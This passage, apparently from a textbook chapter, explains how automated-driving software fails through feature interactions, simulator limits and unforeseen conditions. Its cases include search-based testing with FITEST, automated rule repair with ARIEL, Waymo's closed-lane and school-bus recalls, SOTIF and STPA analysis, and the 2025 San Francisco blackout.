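IEE kept the integration rules of these two versions confidential. In a follow-up, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, published five simplified rules from a system with the same four features. The component goes down the list and activates the feature in the first rule whose condition holds:

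1. If a pedestrian is close and a collision is likely, activate pedestrian protection.
2. If a collision with another object is likely, activate emergency braking.
3. If the car is slower than the car ahead, activate cruise control.
4. If the car is over the speed limit and near the sign, activate sign recognition.
5. If there is a stop sign, activate sign recognition.

Suppose the car is doing 62 km/h behind another doing 70, and both approach a sign that limits the speed to 50. Nobody is in the way, so the first two rules do not apply. Rule 3 does, and cruise control accelerates to keep up. Sign recognition has read the sign correctly and commands the brakes, but the component stops at rule 3 and discards the command. Once the car reaches 70, rule 3 no longer applies, so the component follows rule 4 and brakes. The speed then drops below 70 and cruise control takes over again. The car therefore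 passes the sign about 20 km/h too fast.

Both features worked as intended, and the component followed its rules. The rules were in the wrong order, so the specification was at fault, as with the Mars lander.

### The simulated road

Each test in the 2018 experiment consisted of nine values. Four described the pedestrian's position (two coordinates), direction and walking speed. The others were the speeds of the test car and the car ahead, the position of the car ahead, the position of one traffic sign, and fog density on a ten-level scale. The researchers chose fog over rain and snow because it affected the system's object detection most in their simulator. Ten settings for each value would give a billion tests, which would take about 1,900 years to run at one minute each.

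The team connected IEE's software to PreScan, a commercial simulator that models the physics of cars and their sensors. At each time step, PreScan computes what the sensors would detect, the four features issue commands, and the integration component chooses among them. PreScan then moves the car accordingly and computes the next sensor readings. The simulation is a closed loop because each decision changes what the software receives next.

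The software was still an executable model of the kind carmakers build before designing the final code. Engineers can change a rule cheaply at that stage, but a conflict they discover later may force them to change hardware.

### One score from three measures

A search needs to know which of two harmless drives came closer to an interaction failure. The researchers used three measures, each of which is zero when the condition is met:

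- *Branch distance, B.* The integration component's code splits into branches, each covering one kind of conflict. B measures how far the component was from entering a given branch.
- *Overriding distance, U.* This is zero if the component weakens the command of the feature responsible for a given requirement, for instance by braking less than pedestrian protection commanded.
- *Failure distance, F.* This measures how far the car was from breaking the requirement, for instance its distance from the pedestrian.

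The measures have different units, so the researchers convert each raw distance x to x/(x + 1), which is always between 0 and 1. For one branch and one requirement, the score Ω at time step i is then:

- Ω(i) = 2 + B(i) if the component does not enter the branch;
- Ω(i) = 1 + U(i) if it enters the branch but does not weaken the responsible feature's command;
- Ω(i) = F(i) if it enters the branch and weakens the command.

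The score of the whole test is the lowest Ω(i) in the drive. For example, the requirement might be that the car must not hit a pedestrian, and the component might enter a certain branch only when the pedestrian is within 20 metres. If only the brakes are counted, four invented tests would score as follows.

| What happens at the decisive moment | Raw distance | Converted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
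| The pedestrian never comes closer than 24 metres | 4 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| The component enters the branch and brakes at 33%, where pedestrian protection commanded 30% | 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| The component brakes at 20% instead of 80%, and the car passes 2 metres from the pedestrian | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The component brakes at 20% instead of 80%, and the car hits the pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the stages keeps the search focused on interactions. If the program minimised only the distance to the pedestrian, it could spend hours on collisions that happen because pedestrian protection fails on its own.

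### Sixty days of simulation

The search program, FITEST, has one goal for each pair of branch and requirement. It starts with as many random tests as there are goals, spread widely over the possible values. After simulating them, it stores every test that reached a goal, meaning it scored zero, and drops that goal. For each remaining goal, it keeps the test with the lowest score. It then combines pairs of these tests, changes some values at random, corrects impossible results (such as a leading car that starts behind the test car) and simulates again. The set of tests shrinks as FITEST reaches its goals, which saves computing time. The algorithm FITEST is based on always keeps 50 tests, and in a trial it took more than 24 hours to run ten rounds.

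The five requirements were to hit no pedestrian, hit no car, stop at stop signs, obey the speed limit and keep a safe distance. The researchers counted an interaction failure only if the full system broke a requirement and the responsible feature, driving alone in the same test, did not. With this definition, a program can check for interaction hazards.

For comparison, they also ran FITEST with simpler scores. They did 20 runs with each of the three scores on each version of the system. Each run lasted 12 hours, for a total of 60 days of computing. The table gives the average number of interaction failures per run.

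| Score based on | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branches and failure distance | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches, failure distance and overriding | 5.9 | 7.2 |

The search using the full score therefore found more than twice as many failures as either alternative. All three searches executed every branch of the integration component in every run. Covering every branch is a common target in software testing, but a team that stopped testing at that point could have missed most of these failures.

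IEE's engineers had already written rules for the conflicts they knew about. In two meetings, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues showed them four of the failures, picked at random. The engineers agreed that interactions caused all four, said they had not known about them, and suggested changes to the rules. This is good evidence that the search can find failures that a system's builders did not know about, although the engineers reviewed only those four. The researchers did not compare FITEST with a hazard analysis on paper, so the experiment does not show how many of the failures an analyst would have found.

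The score also rests on the assumption that braking harder is always safer. None of the five requirements forbids braking without cause, and no simulated car drives behind the test car. With these settings, FITEST would never have searched for the needless braking that worried Uber, whereas an STPA table has a place to record it.

### Repairing the rules automatically

The 2020 study addressed the next problem, how to change a rule without disrupting the others. It examined two systems with 204 integration rules each. The tests were written by hand by the systems' developers and did not come from FITEST. Four of the nine tests for one system failed, as did two of the seven for the other.

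The repair program, ARIEL, finds the rule that was active when each failure occurred and gives more weight to severe failures. It then changes a threshold or an operator in a suspect rule, or moves the rule up or down the list, and reruns all the tests. ARIEL keeps partial repairs and builds on them. Because one pass through the tests takes 20 to 30 minutes, it tries one candidate repair at a time.

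ARIEL repaired every failure in all 20 runs on each system, taking five hours on average for one and eleven for the other. Random changes of the same kind, with a limit of 16 hours, repaired everything in 12 of 20 runs on the first system and 5 of 20 on the second. When asked for their own solutions, the engineers nearly always proposed an extra rule for the situation at hand. After seeing ARIEL's changes, they preferred those, because a growing list of rules is hard to maintain and each addition can cause new faults. ARIEL cannot repair failures caused by a missing rule.

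For the speed limit case, ARIEL moved the sign rule above the cruise control rule and made it take effect farther from the sign. In the simplified list, however, the stop sign rule is still below cruise control, so a car following a faster one could run a stop sign for the same reason it ignored the speed limit. One of the real system's other rules may prevent this. Such a repair is only as reliable as the tests it is based on, and nine tests are few for 204 rules. The developers had designed those tests to execute every branch, but tests meeting that standard had revealed little in the 2018 experiment.

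### Testing a network alone and in the loop

FITEST treats each feature as a black box. When a feature contains a neural network, developers usually test the network by itself first, comparing its outputs on recorded images with the correct ones. These offline, or open-loop, tests are quick because they need no simulation. If they predicted how the network drives, much of the simulator testing would be unnecessary.

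Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, checked this with three public networks that steer a car from camera images. They created 90 simulated scenarios and tested each network in two ways. In the offline test, the network saw images from a correctly driven car and passed if its steering error averaged less than 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car itself and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

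The two verdicts differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline but failed in the loop. In one of these, the network's error was below one degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane's centre. Small errors add up in the loop. A car travelling at 30 km/h and one degree off course drifts a metre sideways in about seven seconds. Offline, the next image comes from a car in the correct position, so the drift never builds up.

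Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions, such as road shape or weather, under which offline test results could replace closed-loop testing. No rule they found was more than 71% accurate at predicting when the two kinds of test would agree. The exact percentages may not hold for better driving networks, because the ones tested failed 72 to 76 of the 90 closed-loop scenarios.

The same question arises for current end-to-end driving models, which plan the car's whole path from sensor data. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for such models. Across seven models, the traditional offline measure, which is the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score. The 2025 benchmark *DriveE2E* provides a smaller example, in which the model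 with the smallest path error was not the best driver, although the one with the largest error was the worst.

A newer offline score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, does much better. It checks whether the planned path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress towards the destination. Its ranking of eight models correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes that *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes as the default closed-loop benchmark for these models. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo reporting that offline error predicts closed-loop failures quite regularly among models of the same design, but not across designs.

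So a good offline test can help developers pick promising models, but it is weaker evidence that a particular model is safe. SafeDrive, the model with the best offline collision score, came only fifth of eight in the loop. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also write that the scoring protocol behind these figures reports slow driving separately. A more basic limit is that NAVSIM replays other cars' recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the model cuts in front of another car, that car does not react, so the test leaves out the interaction that may cause the crash.

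### Newer searches

The 2018 method depended on an integration component whose code the researchers could read. An end-to-end model has no list of rules and no separate features to override, so two of FITEST's three measures can't be applied to it. They still work for systems with explicit rules. For other systems, a search has to rely mainly on what the car does, such as how close it comes to another vehicle. Recent work has concentrated on improving the scenarios.

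Scripted traffic can be replaced with cars that run the driving software themselves. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car avoids a car that follows a fixed path. When the same driving software controls both cars, with the same starting points and destinations, they collide because each adjusts its path in response to the other. The paper's program, EVITA, compares each car's planned path with its plan a moment earlier. If the plan has changed sharply and another car, a traffic light or a sign is the likely reason, EVITA records an interaction. It then searches for scenarios with many different interactions among as few cars as possible. EVITA produced a greater variety of interactions than DoppelTest, an earlier tool for several cars. Variety is an indirect measure of hazard, since most interactions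 between cars are harmless, but it lets the search explore behaviour for which nobody has written a requirement.

Another approach, *Dynasto* (2026), trains a program to control the other road users and uses an evolutionary search to set the starting conditions. It aims to find varied failures in which the other road users still behave plausibly, since a simulated driver who rams the test car reveals little about the car's software.

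Language models can also write the scenarios. Most earlier tools of this type needed a person to describe each scene first, which is slow when a team wants thousands. *TrafficAlign* (2026) presents a system that turns a scene description into a formal script, so a program can check the scene before simulating it. In tests on three driving models, its scenarios led to a collision rate up to 10.8% higher than those of ChatScene, an earlier system. The scenarios were therefore harder for those models, but the result does not show how often such scenes occur on real roads, or which dangerous scenes the language model did not write.

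### How far to trust the simulator

A failure in simulation is evidence of a real hazard only if the simulator models the car and the road accurately. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator affects results by running 592 scenarios in both a detailed simulator and a simple one. The simple one used simpler physics and gave the driving software exact positions instead of sensor data. The two simulators produced the same result, safe or unsafe, in 78.5% of the scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another.

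In scenarios where a slower car pulls into the test car's lane, a search using only the simple simulator completed about 610 tests per run but found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. A search using only the detailed simulator ran about 320 tests and found 129 failures on average. The researchers then trained a program to predict where the two simulators would agree and used the simple one only there, which raised the average to 177 failures in the same time. Across all the systems and scenarios, the combination found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone.

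The simple simulator still missed some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues repeated a sample of tests that had passed there in the detailed simulator, 20% failed for one system and 16% for the other. The detailed simulator is also only a model. Ul Haq and colleagues compared simulated images with matching real ones, and for two of their networks the steering errors were similar in more than 95% of the comparisons. For the third they were similar in only 66%, and wherever they differed, the network did worse on the simulated images. Some failures that engineers find in simulation will therefore never happen on a road, and testing on a track is the obvious way to identify them.

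No search of this kind can prove that it has found every failure. FITEST's results levelled off after about ten hours, which could mean that few failures remained or that the search had stopped making progress. Some of its goals may be unreachable, because not every requirement can be broken in every branch, and the researchers could not tell which goals these were. Model checking, which examines every state that a formal model can reach, can prove that a failure is absent from the model. But Ben Abdessalem and colleagues argued in 2018 that it could not handle the continuous movement of cars and pedestrians in their system, and that most earlier studies using it had looked only at pairs of features.

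Even a complete search would cover only the values that somebody chose to vary. The 2018 tests had one pedestrian, one car ahead and one sign, a setup IEE's experts suggested to keep the simulations manageable. The nine values did not include a closed road, and they could not have reproduced the crash in Tempe because they also left out darkness and a person pushing a bicycle.

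## Waymo and road closures: conditions that the design did not foresee

In 2026 Waymo twice took its driverless taxis off freeways across the United States because they kept entering lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. It started in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, then added Miami and Austin.

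### Ramp signs, cones and a patrol car

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describes the first cases. Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

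On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. The next day Waymo began its first general pause of freeway rides.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars, which for a driverless fleet mostly means updating the software. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more use of remote assistance, in which people at a distance respond to a car's requests for guidance without driving it. That help depends on enough people being free to respond, as a blackout in San Francisco showed in December 2025. Freeway rides resumed from 25 June.

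The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a later recall report that counts at least eight events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass a California Highway Patrol car during a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic while others clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it.

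California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because earlier corrections had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. The DMV cited the traffic break and a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, which three cars had entered on 5 November. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets, including those outside California, where the order did not apply. Its cars still carry passengers on other roads.

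Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) takes this to be the whole fleet. One recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had corrected with new software before filing. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy for that defect and was keeping the cars off freeways. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events of October and November.

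### An update that changed how cars treated school buses

An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), followed a similar pattern. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no known problems around school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, the software could treat the car as blocking the bus and drive it on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

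Waymo's monitoring picked up the first such case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating why more of their cars were passing stopped school buses. The whole fleet had the correction by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The old feature worked as designed, but the new prediction method became dangerous in combination with it. This is a real case of the problem that the hypothetical vision model and braking planner illustrated earlier. As in the conflict between cruise control and sign recognition, the software had two reasonable aims and gave priority to the wrong one. Waymo's explanation for the May closures is consistent with the same kind of mistake, in which the software ranks avoiding another hazard above staying out of a work zone.

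### Safety of the intended functionality

ISO 26262 is a safety standard for cars that covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards from a system that works as built but is inadequate for a situation. Engineers call this weakness a functional insufficiency. It can lie in the specification, for example if nobody wrote a rule for traffic breaks, or in performance, if the rule exists but the cameras and software do not recognise traffic cones well enough to apply it.

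A triggering condition is an environmental circumstance that exposes the insufficiency. A row of cones is harmless to a car that interprets it correctly, so analysts must describe the condition and the insufficiency together. Floodwater was the triggering condition in another Waymo recall in May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop.

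The search for triggering conditions starts from the system's operational design domain (ODD). *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4* (Yang, Di and colleagues) describes an ODD under six headings from NHTSA: physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed limits, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions, and zones, which include construction zones. California approves each company's ODD. In a filing with the state's utilities commission, Waymo attached the ODD statement and map that the DMV had approved on 21 November 2025.

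Each time Waymo paused freeway service, it narrowed the ODD. A company can reliably exclude a whole class of road, because the car can use its map to determine whether it is on a freeway. Excluding only closed lanes would have posed the same problem as excluding fog, because the car would first have to detect the closure.

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous.

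| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a type of closure that the car has met in tests and handles well | Area 2: a gap between cones, once Waymo had studied the events of 18 May |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an odd road layout that nobody has listed but the car handles anyway | Area 3: a type of closure that nobody has listed and the car drives into |

Engineers try to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. When they discover a dangerous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful correction moves it to area 1. Waymo judged in June that its correction was good enough to resume freeway service. If the October closures resembled those in May, the correction was inadequate for a hazard already in area 2. If they differed in a way that affected how the software behaved, they had still been in area 3.

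Waymo knew before the events of April that roadworks are common on freeways, but its engineers evidently did not foresee how particular signs, cones and traffic would combine with the software's priorities. A team can list "construction zone" as a known scenario and still be unaware of many of the situations it includes.

### From a ramp sign to a road crew

The following chain combines the Phoenix, Bay Area and Interstate 280 events into one imagined night. No single car is known to have done all of this, and the software errors in the second and third rows are partly conjecture.

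| Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary sign closes the ramp | The software does not recognise the sign | Joins the freeway and treats every lane as open |
| Cones close the right lane, and a truck crawls along in the open one | The software ranks avoiding the truck above staying out of the coned lane | Drives between two cones |
| A patrol car weaves ahead with its lights on | The software treats the patrol car as slow traffic | Passes it on the shoulder |

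The hazard is that the car is now travelling at speed towards people on foot, who believe the police have stopped the traffic. It becomes a loss if a worker steps out from behind a truck.

A human driver reads the sign, the cones and the patrol car as one message, that the road ahead is closed. A system with no adequate concept of a closure may miss all three for the same reason, so they may not provide three independent layers of protection. A car that misses each of them once in 100 times would miss all three once in a million times if the misses were independent, but close to once in 100 times in the worst case.

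Engineers can break the chain at any row. Waymo's most robust June measure was probably the instruction to slow down when the car might be in a construction zone, because it does not require the software to identify the zone with certainty. It still fails if the software detects no sign of one.

### Using STPA to find the conditions

The chain above came from events that had already happened. To find such conditions in advance, analysts can use STPA, the method applied earlier to the Tempe crash. They start with an unsafe control action and ask what conditions on the road would lead the software to take it.

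Yang and colleagues used STPA on a highway pilot, a function that drives the car on motorways while a person stands ready to take over. They divided the software into three controllers. The strategic controller sets the goal of the trip, the tactical one chooses manoeuvres, and the operational one steers and brakes to follow the chosen path. If the tactical controller mistakenly chooses to enter a coned-off lane, an operational controller that follows the path perfectly will still drive the car into it.

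They argue that scenarios should result from the analysis, because a list drawn up beforehand omits whatever its makers did not think of. Their own results do not fully achieve this. They found 13 hazards and 24 control flows, but this count covers only the strategic and operational controllers, not the tactical one, which they consider the most critical. The unsafe control actions they list include steering or braking too late "during unplanned situations while driving", but someone still has to identify those situations.

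Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, cite an earlier method by Khastgir and colleagues that takes this next step by deriving the elements of test scenarios from hazards and unsafe control actions. A small invented example shows the idea. The unsafe control action is "The tactical controller moves the car into a closed lane while people are working there." The controller might do this because it believes the lane is open or because it believes something else is more dangerous. Those two explanations suggest what to vary:

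- how the crew has marked the closure: a sign, cones, a lit arrow board or a patrol car;
- whether the closure is in the car's map data;
- what is in the open lane: nothing, a slow vehicle or debris;
- whether it is day or night.

These options combine to make 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 scenes to test. A search program like FITEST could then vary the gaps between cones and the speeds of other vehicles within each scene. The list includes a slow vehicle in the open lane only because the analyst asked about competing dangers. Waymo described this kind of combination after 18 May.

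Such a list still depends on what the people writing it know. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, and an engineer from elsewhere might not think of a patrol car that weaves across the road on purpose. Highway patrol officers and road crews would, so a company preparing to operate on freeways has good reason to include them in the analysis.

Kou and colleagues trace causes further back, to the development of an end-to-end model that drives a car on highways. They list operation outside the ODD as a hazard, and they treat gaps in the scenes that developers prepare for training as unsafe control actions. If the developers included no closures at night, for example, the model might never learn to recognise one. Kou and colleagues argue that conventional STPA would miss most of these causes because it examines only the system in operation. This criticism applies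 more to how STPA is commonly used than to the method itself, since Leveson's control structures can already include engineers and managers.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

However an analyst draws up the list, some kinds of event will be missing from it. The Good-Turing estimate puts a number on the gap. It is named after the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it from wartime codebreaking. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is approximately

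N₁ / N,

where N is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose a fleet has logged 400 events in which a car handled a road closure badly, and analysts have sorted them into 40 kinds.

| How often the kind occurred | Kinds | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 9 | 18 |
| 3 to 20 times | 14 | 120 |
| More than 20 times | 5 | 250 |

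The estimate is 12 / 400, or 3%, so about 30 of the next 1,000 events should belong to kinds that are not yet in the log. The method treats each logged event as if it had come last and counts those whose kind does not appear among the other 399. There are 12 of these, each the only example of its kind.

For SOTIF, this gives a rough measure of how much of area 3 remains, and a reason to keep testing while many kinds of event have occurred only once. It does not measure how dangerous the unseen kinds are. It also depends on how finely the analysts sort events into kinds. If they merge similar kinds until only four have occurred just once, the estimate drops to 1% even though road conditions are the same.

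The calculation also assumes that events are independent and come from the same unchanging mix. The first assumption easily fails for fleets. Suppose that 100 of the 400 events came from one badly marked closure that 100 cars passed on the same night, and that no other event was of that kind. An analyst who counts that closure once has 301 events and 13 kinds seen once, so the estimate rises from 3% to 4.3%. The seven Waymo cars that entered closed lanes on 18 May may likewise amount to fewer than seven independent observations.

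A software update violates the second assumption, because the log records how the old software behaved. Waymo's driving records from the first half of 2025, however long, could not have given the probability of the school-bus problem that arrived with the August release. Expansion to new places has a similar effect. A log from Phoenix contains little information about California's traffic breaks, and years of city driving reveal little about closed freeway lanes. Engineers can replay old events with the new software in simulation, which reduces the problem with updates, but they cannot replay events from roads where the cars have never been.

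### An 82% reduction in injury crashes

Waymo's overall safety record looks much better than its record with closures. According to Potter, Waymo claims that its cars, driving with nobody behind the wheel, have had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

These figures are compatible with a serious hazard in closed lanes, because they measure injury crashes and Waymo has so far reported none from this hazard. Suppose, for round numbers, that Waymo's cars have driven 270 million miles and that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. Over this distance, human drivers would have 270 injury crashes and Waymo's cars would have about 49. Waymo's reports for 2026 describe about two dozen entries into closed lanes. If each had a 1% chance of injuring someone, together they would add an expected 0.24 injury crashes.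 Even if one car had hit a road crew and killed four people, that would have added one injury crash, and the reduction would still have rounded to 82%.

The average probably also includes little of the relevant driving, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and has since paused them twice. And an average over all road users can hide a change in who bears the risk. Waymo's cars may make passengers and other drivers much safer but make people repairing a freeway less safe.

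Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and points to its crash record as evidence that its cars make roads safer. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company told CNN such problems affect a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is a sound argument against taking the cars off all roads, since many of the trips would then go to human drivers, who crash more often. It is a weak defence of the freeway service, because a human driver who misreads a row of cones makes one error, but thousands of cars running the same software can all make it, as seven did on one day in May.

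The DMV based its conclusion on the fact that cars entered closed lanes after Waymo corrected the software in June, and again after it updated the software on 6 November. This is direct evidence of how the cars handle closed lanes, and it justified the order better than any crash average could have justified lifting it. The department also restricted only freeways, which left most of the benefit that Waymo claims in place.

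Before the department allows freeway driving again, it wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has set no date, and Potter's account gives no numerical threshold. By a standard calculation, if cars pass n closures in a row without entering one, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate of entry is below about 3/n. Showing that cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters in a row without an entry, with varied closures and the same software throughout. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and these tests can provide such encounters at lower risk as long as the specialists keep watching the road.

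## The San Francisco blackout: many cars, few remote assistants

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the cars sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and early that evening the assistants could not keep up with the requests. Cars waited at intersections for an answer, and stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance, fire crews and public transport.

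The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless taxi services, asked for details. Waymo said little at a public conference on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It gave the main figures in writing on 30 January, and the city replied two weeks later.

### Two accounts of the evening

Waymo (2026) told the commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The city gave its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency management departments. The sequence below combines the two filings with a text message quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

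| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because of power cuts at its own facilities; 911 dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
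| 5:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 | Dispatchers send crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and ask driverless car companies to avoid the area; a Waymo car later blocks one of the fire units |
| 5:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about the same car |
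| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the clearing of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports than at any other time that day |

Between 2 p.m. and midnight, the city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several cars at once. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The number of 911 calls was already about 40% above average that day.

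The two accounts differ on when the trouble started. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours. But firefighters moved a car at 2:20, and the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, testified that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both statements could be true if the early cars stopped for reasons other than dark signals.

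The accounts also give different impressions of how the evening ended. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55, but the city's reports peaked after that. The suspension prevented new rides, but the cars still had to get off the streets. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four.

The city's figures are rough. Most came from calls to its 311 and 911 lines, and staff handling emergencies often skipped the paperwork, so the true number of incidents was probably higher. SFMTA also concedes that comparing the figures with those from the previous Saturday, which had no blackout, cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout itself. The delays to the ambulance and the fire units are stronger evidence, because the fire department's dispatch records identify the Waymo cars that caused them.

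### 1,593 stops

Waymo logged 1,593 stops in the affected area during those eleven hours. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve it manually. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area, so it seems to have counted stops as cars.

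The total number of stops is a poor measure of how badly the cars obstructed the city, because Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted. If they lasted two minutes on average, the cars stood still for 53 hours in total; if they lasted ten, for 266 hours. The 96% figure does not help, since a car that drives on after half an hour counts the same as one that drives on after two minutes.

The total also doesn't reflect where each car stopped, so a car in a parking bay counts the same as one across the entrance to a fire station. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as a congested merge or other drivers' erratic behaviour, and that nobody can be sure whether a car really needed help without reviewing each case. This is a fair objection to treating all 1,593 stops as failures at dark signals, but Waymo has the logs and could do the review. According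 to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March 2026 but declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

### A cautious rule in hundreds of cars

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, as a precaution. The rule makes sense for a single car, because waiting a few seconds does little harm and a wrong decision at a dark intersection could kill somebody.

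The remote assistants work in a shared pool. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo explained that the assistants do not watch particular cars. When a car sends a question, the system passes it to a free assistant with the right certification, who answers within seconds and returns to the pool. Waymo staffs the pool to match the demand it expects in each city at each time of day.

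A pool like this is efficient as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose requests arrive independently, at an average of five a minute. More than ten will then arrive in only about 1.4% of minutes, so a team that can answer ten a minute will rarely fall behind. In a blackout, requests are no longer independent, because one event causes hundreds of cars to send the same question at once. Quick answers under normal conditions are therefore no evidence that the team can cope with a blackout.

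According to the same letter, the software in ordinary driving resolves most requests for help on its own before an assistant replies. At dark signals, however, some cars waited in place for a reply.

All of this can happen without a broken part in the car. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The power grid and the traffic lights did fail, but they are part of the cars' environment, and Waymo had designed the cars to handle dark signals. The same rule had worked in smaller outages. In the terms of SOTIF, the safety standard discussed in the previous section, a dark signal was a known condition, but hundreds of cars meeting dark signals at once was a different condition that Waymo had not prepared for.

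### A queue with ten assistants

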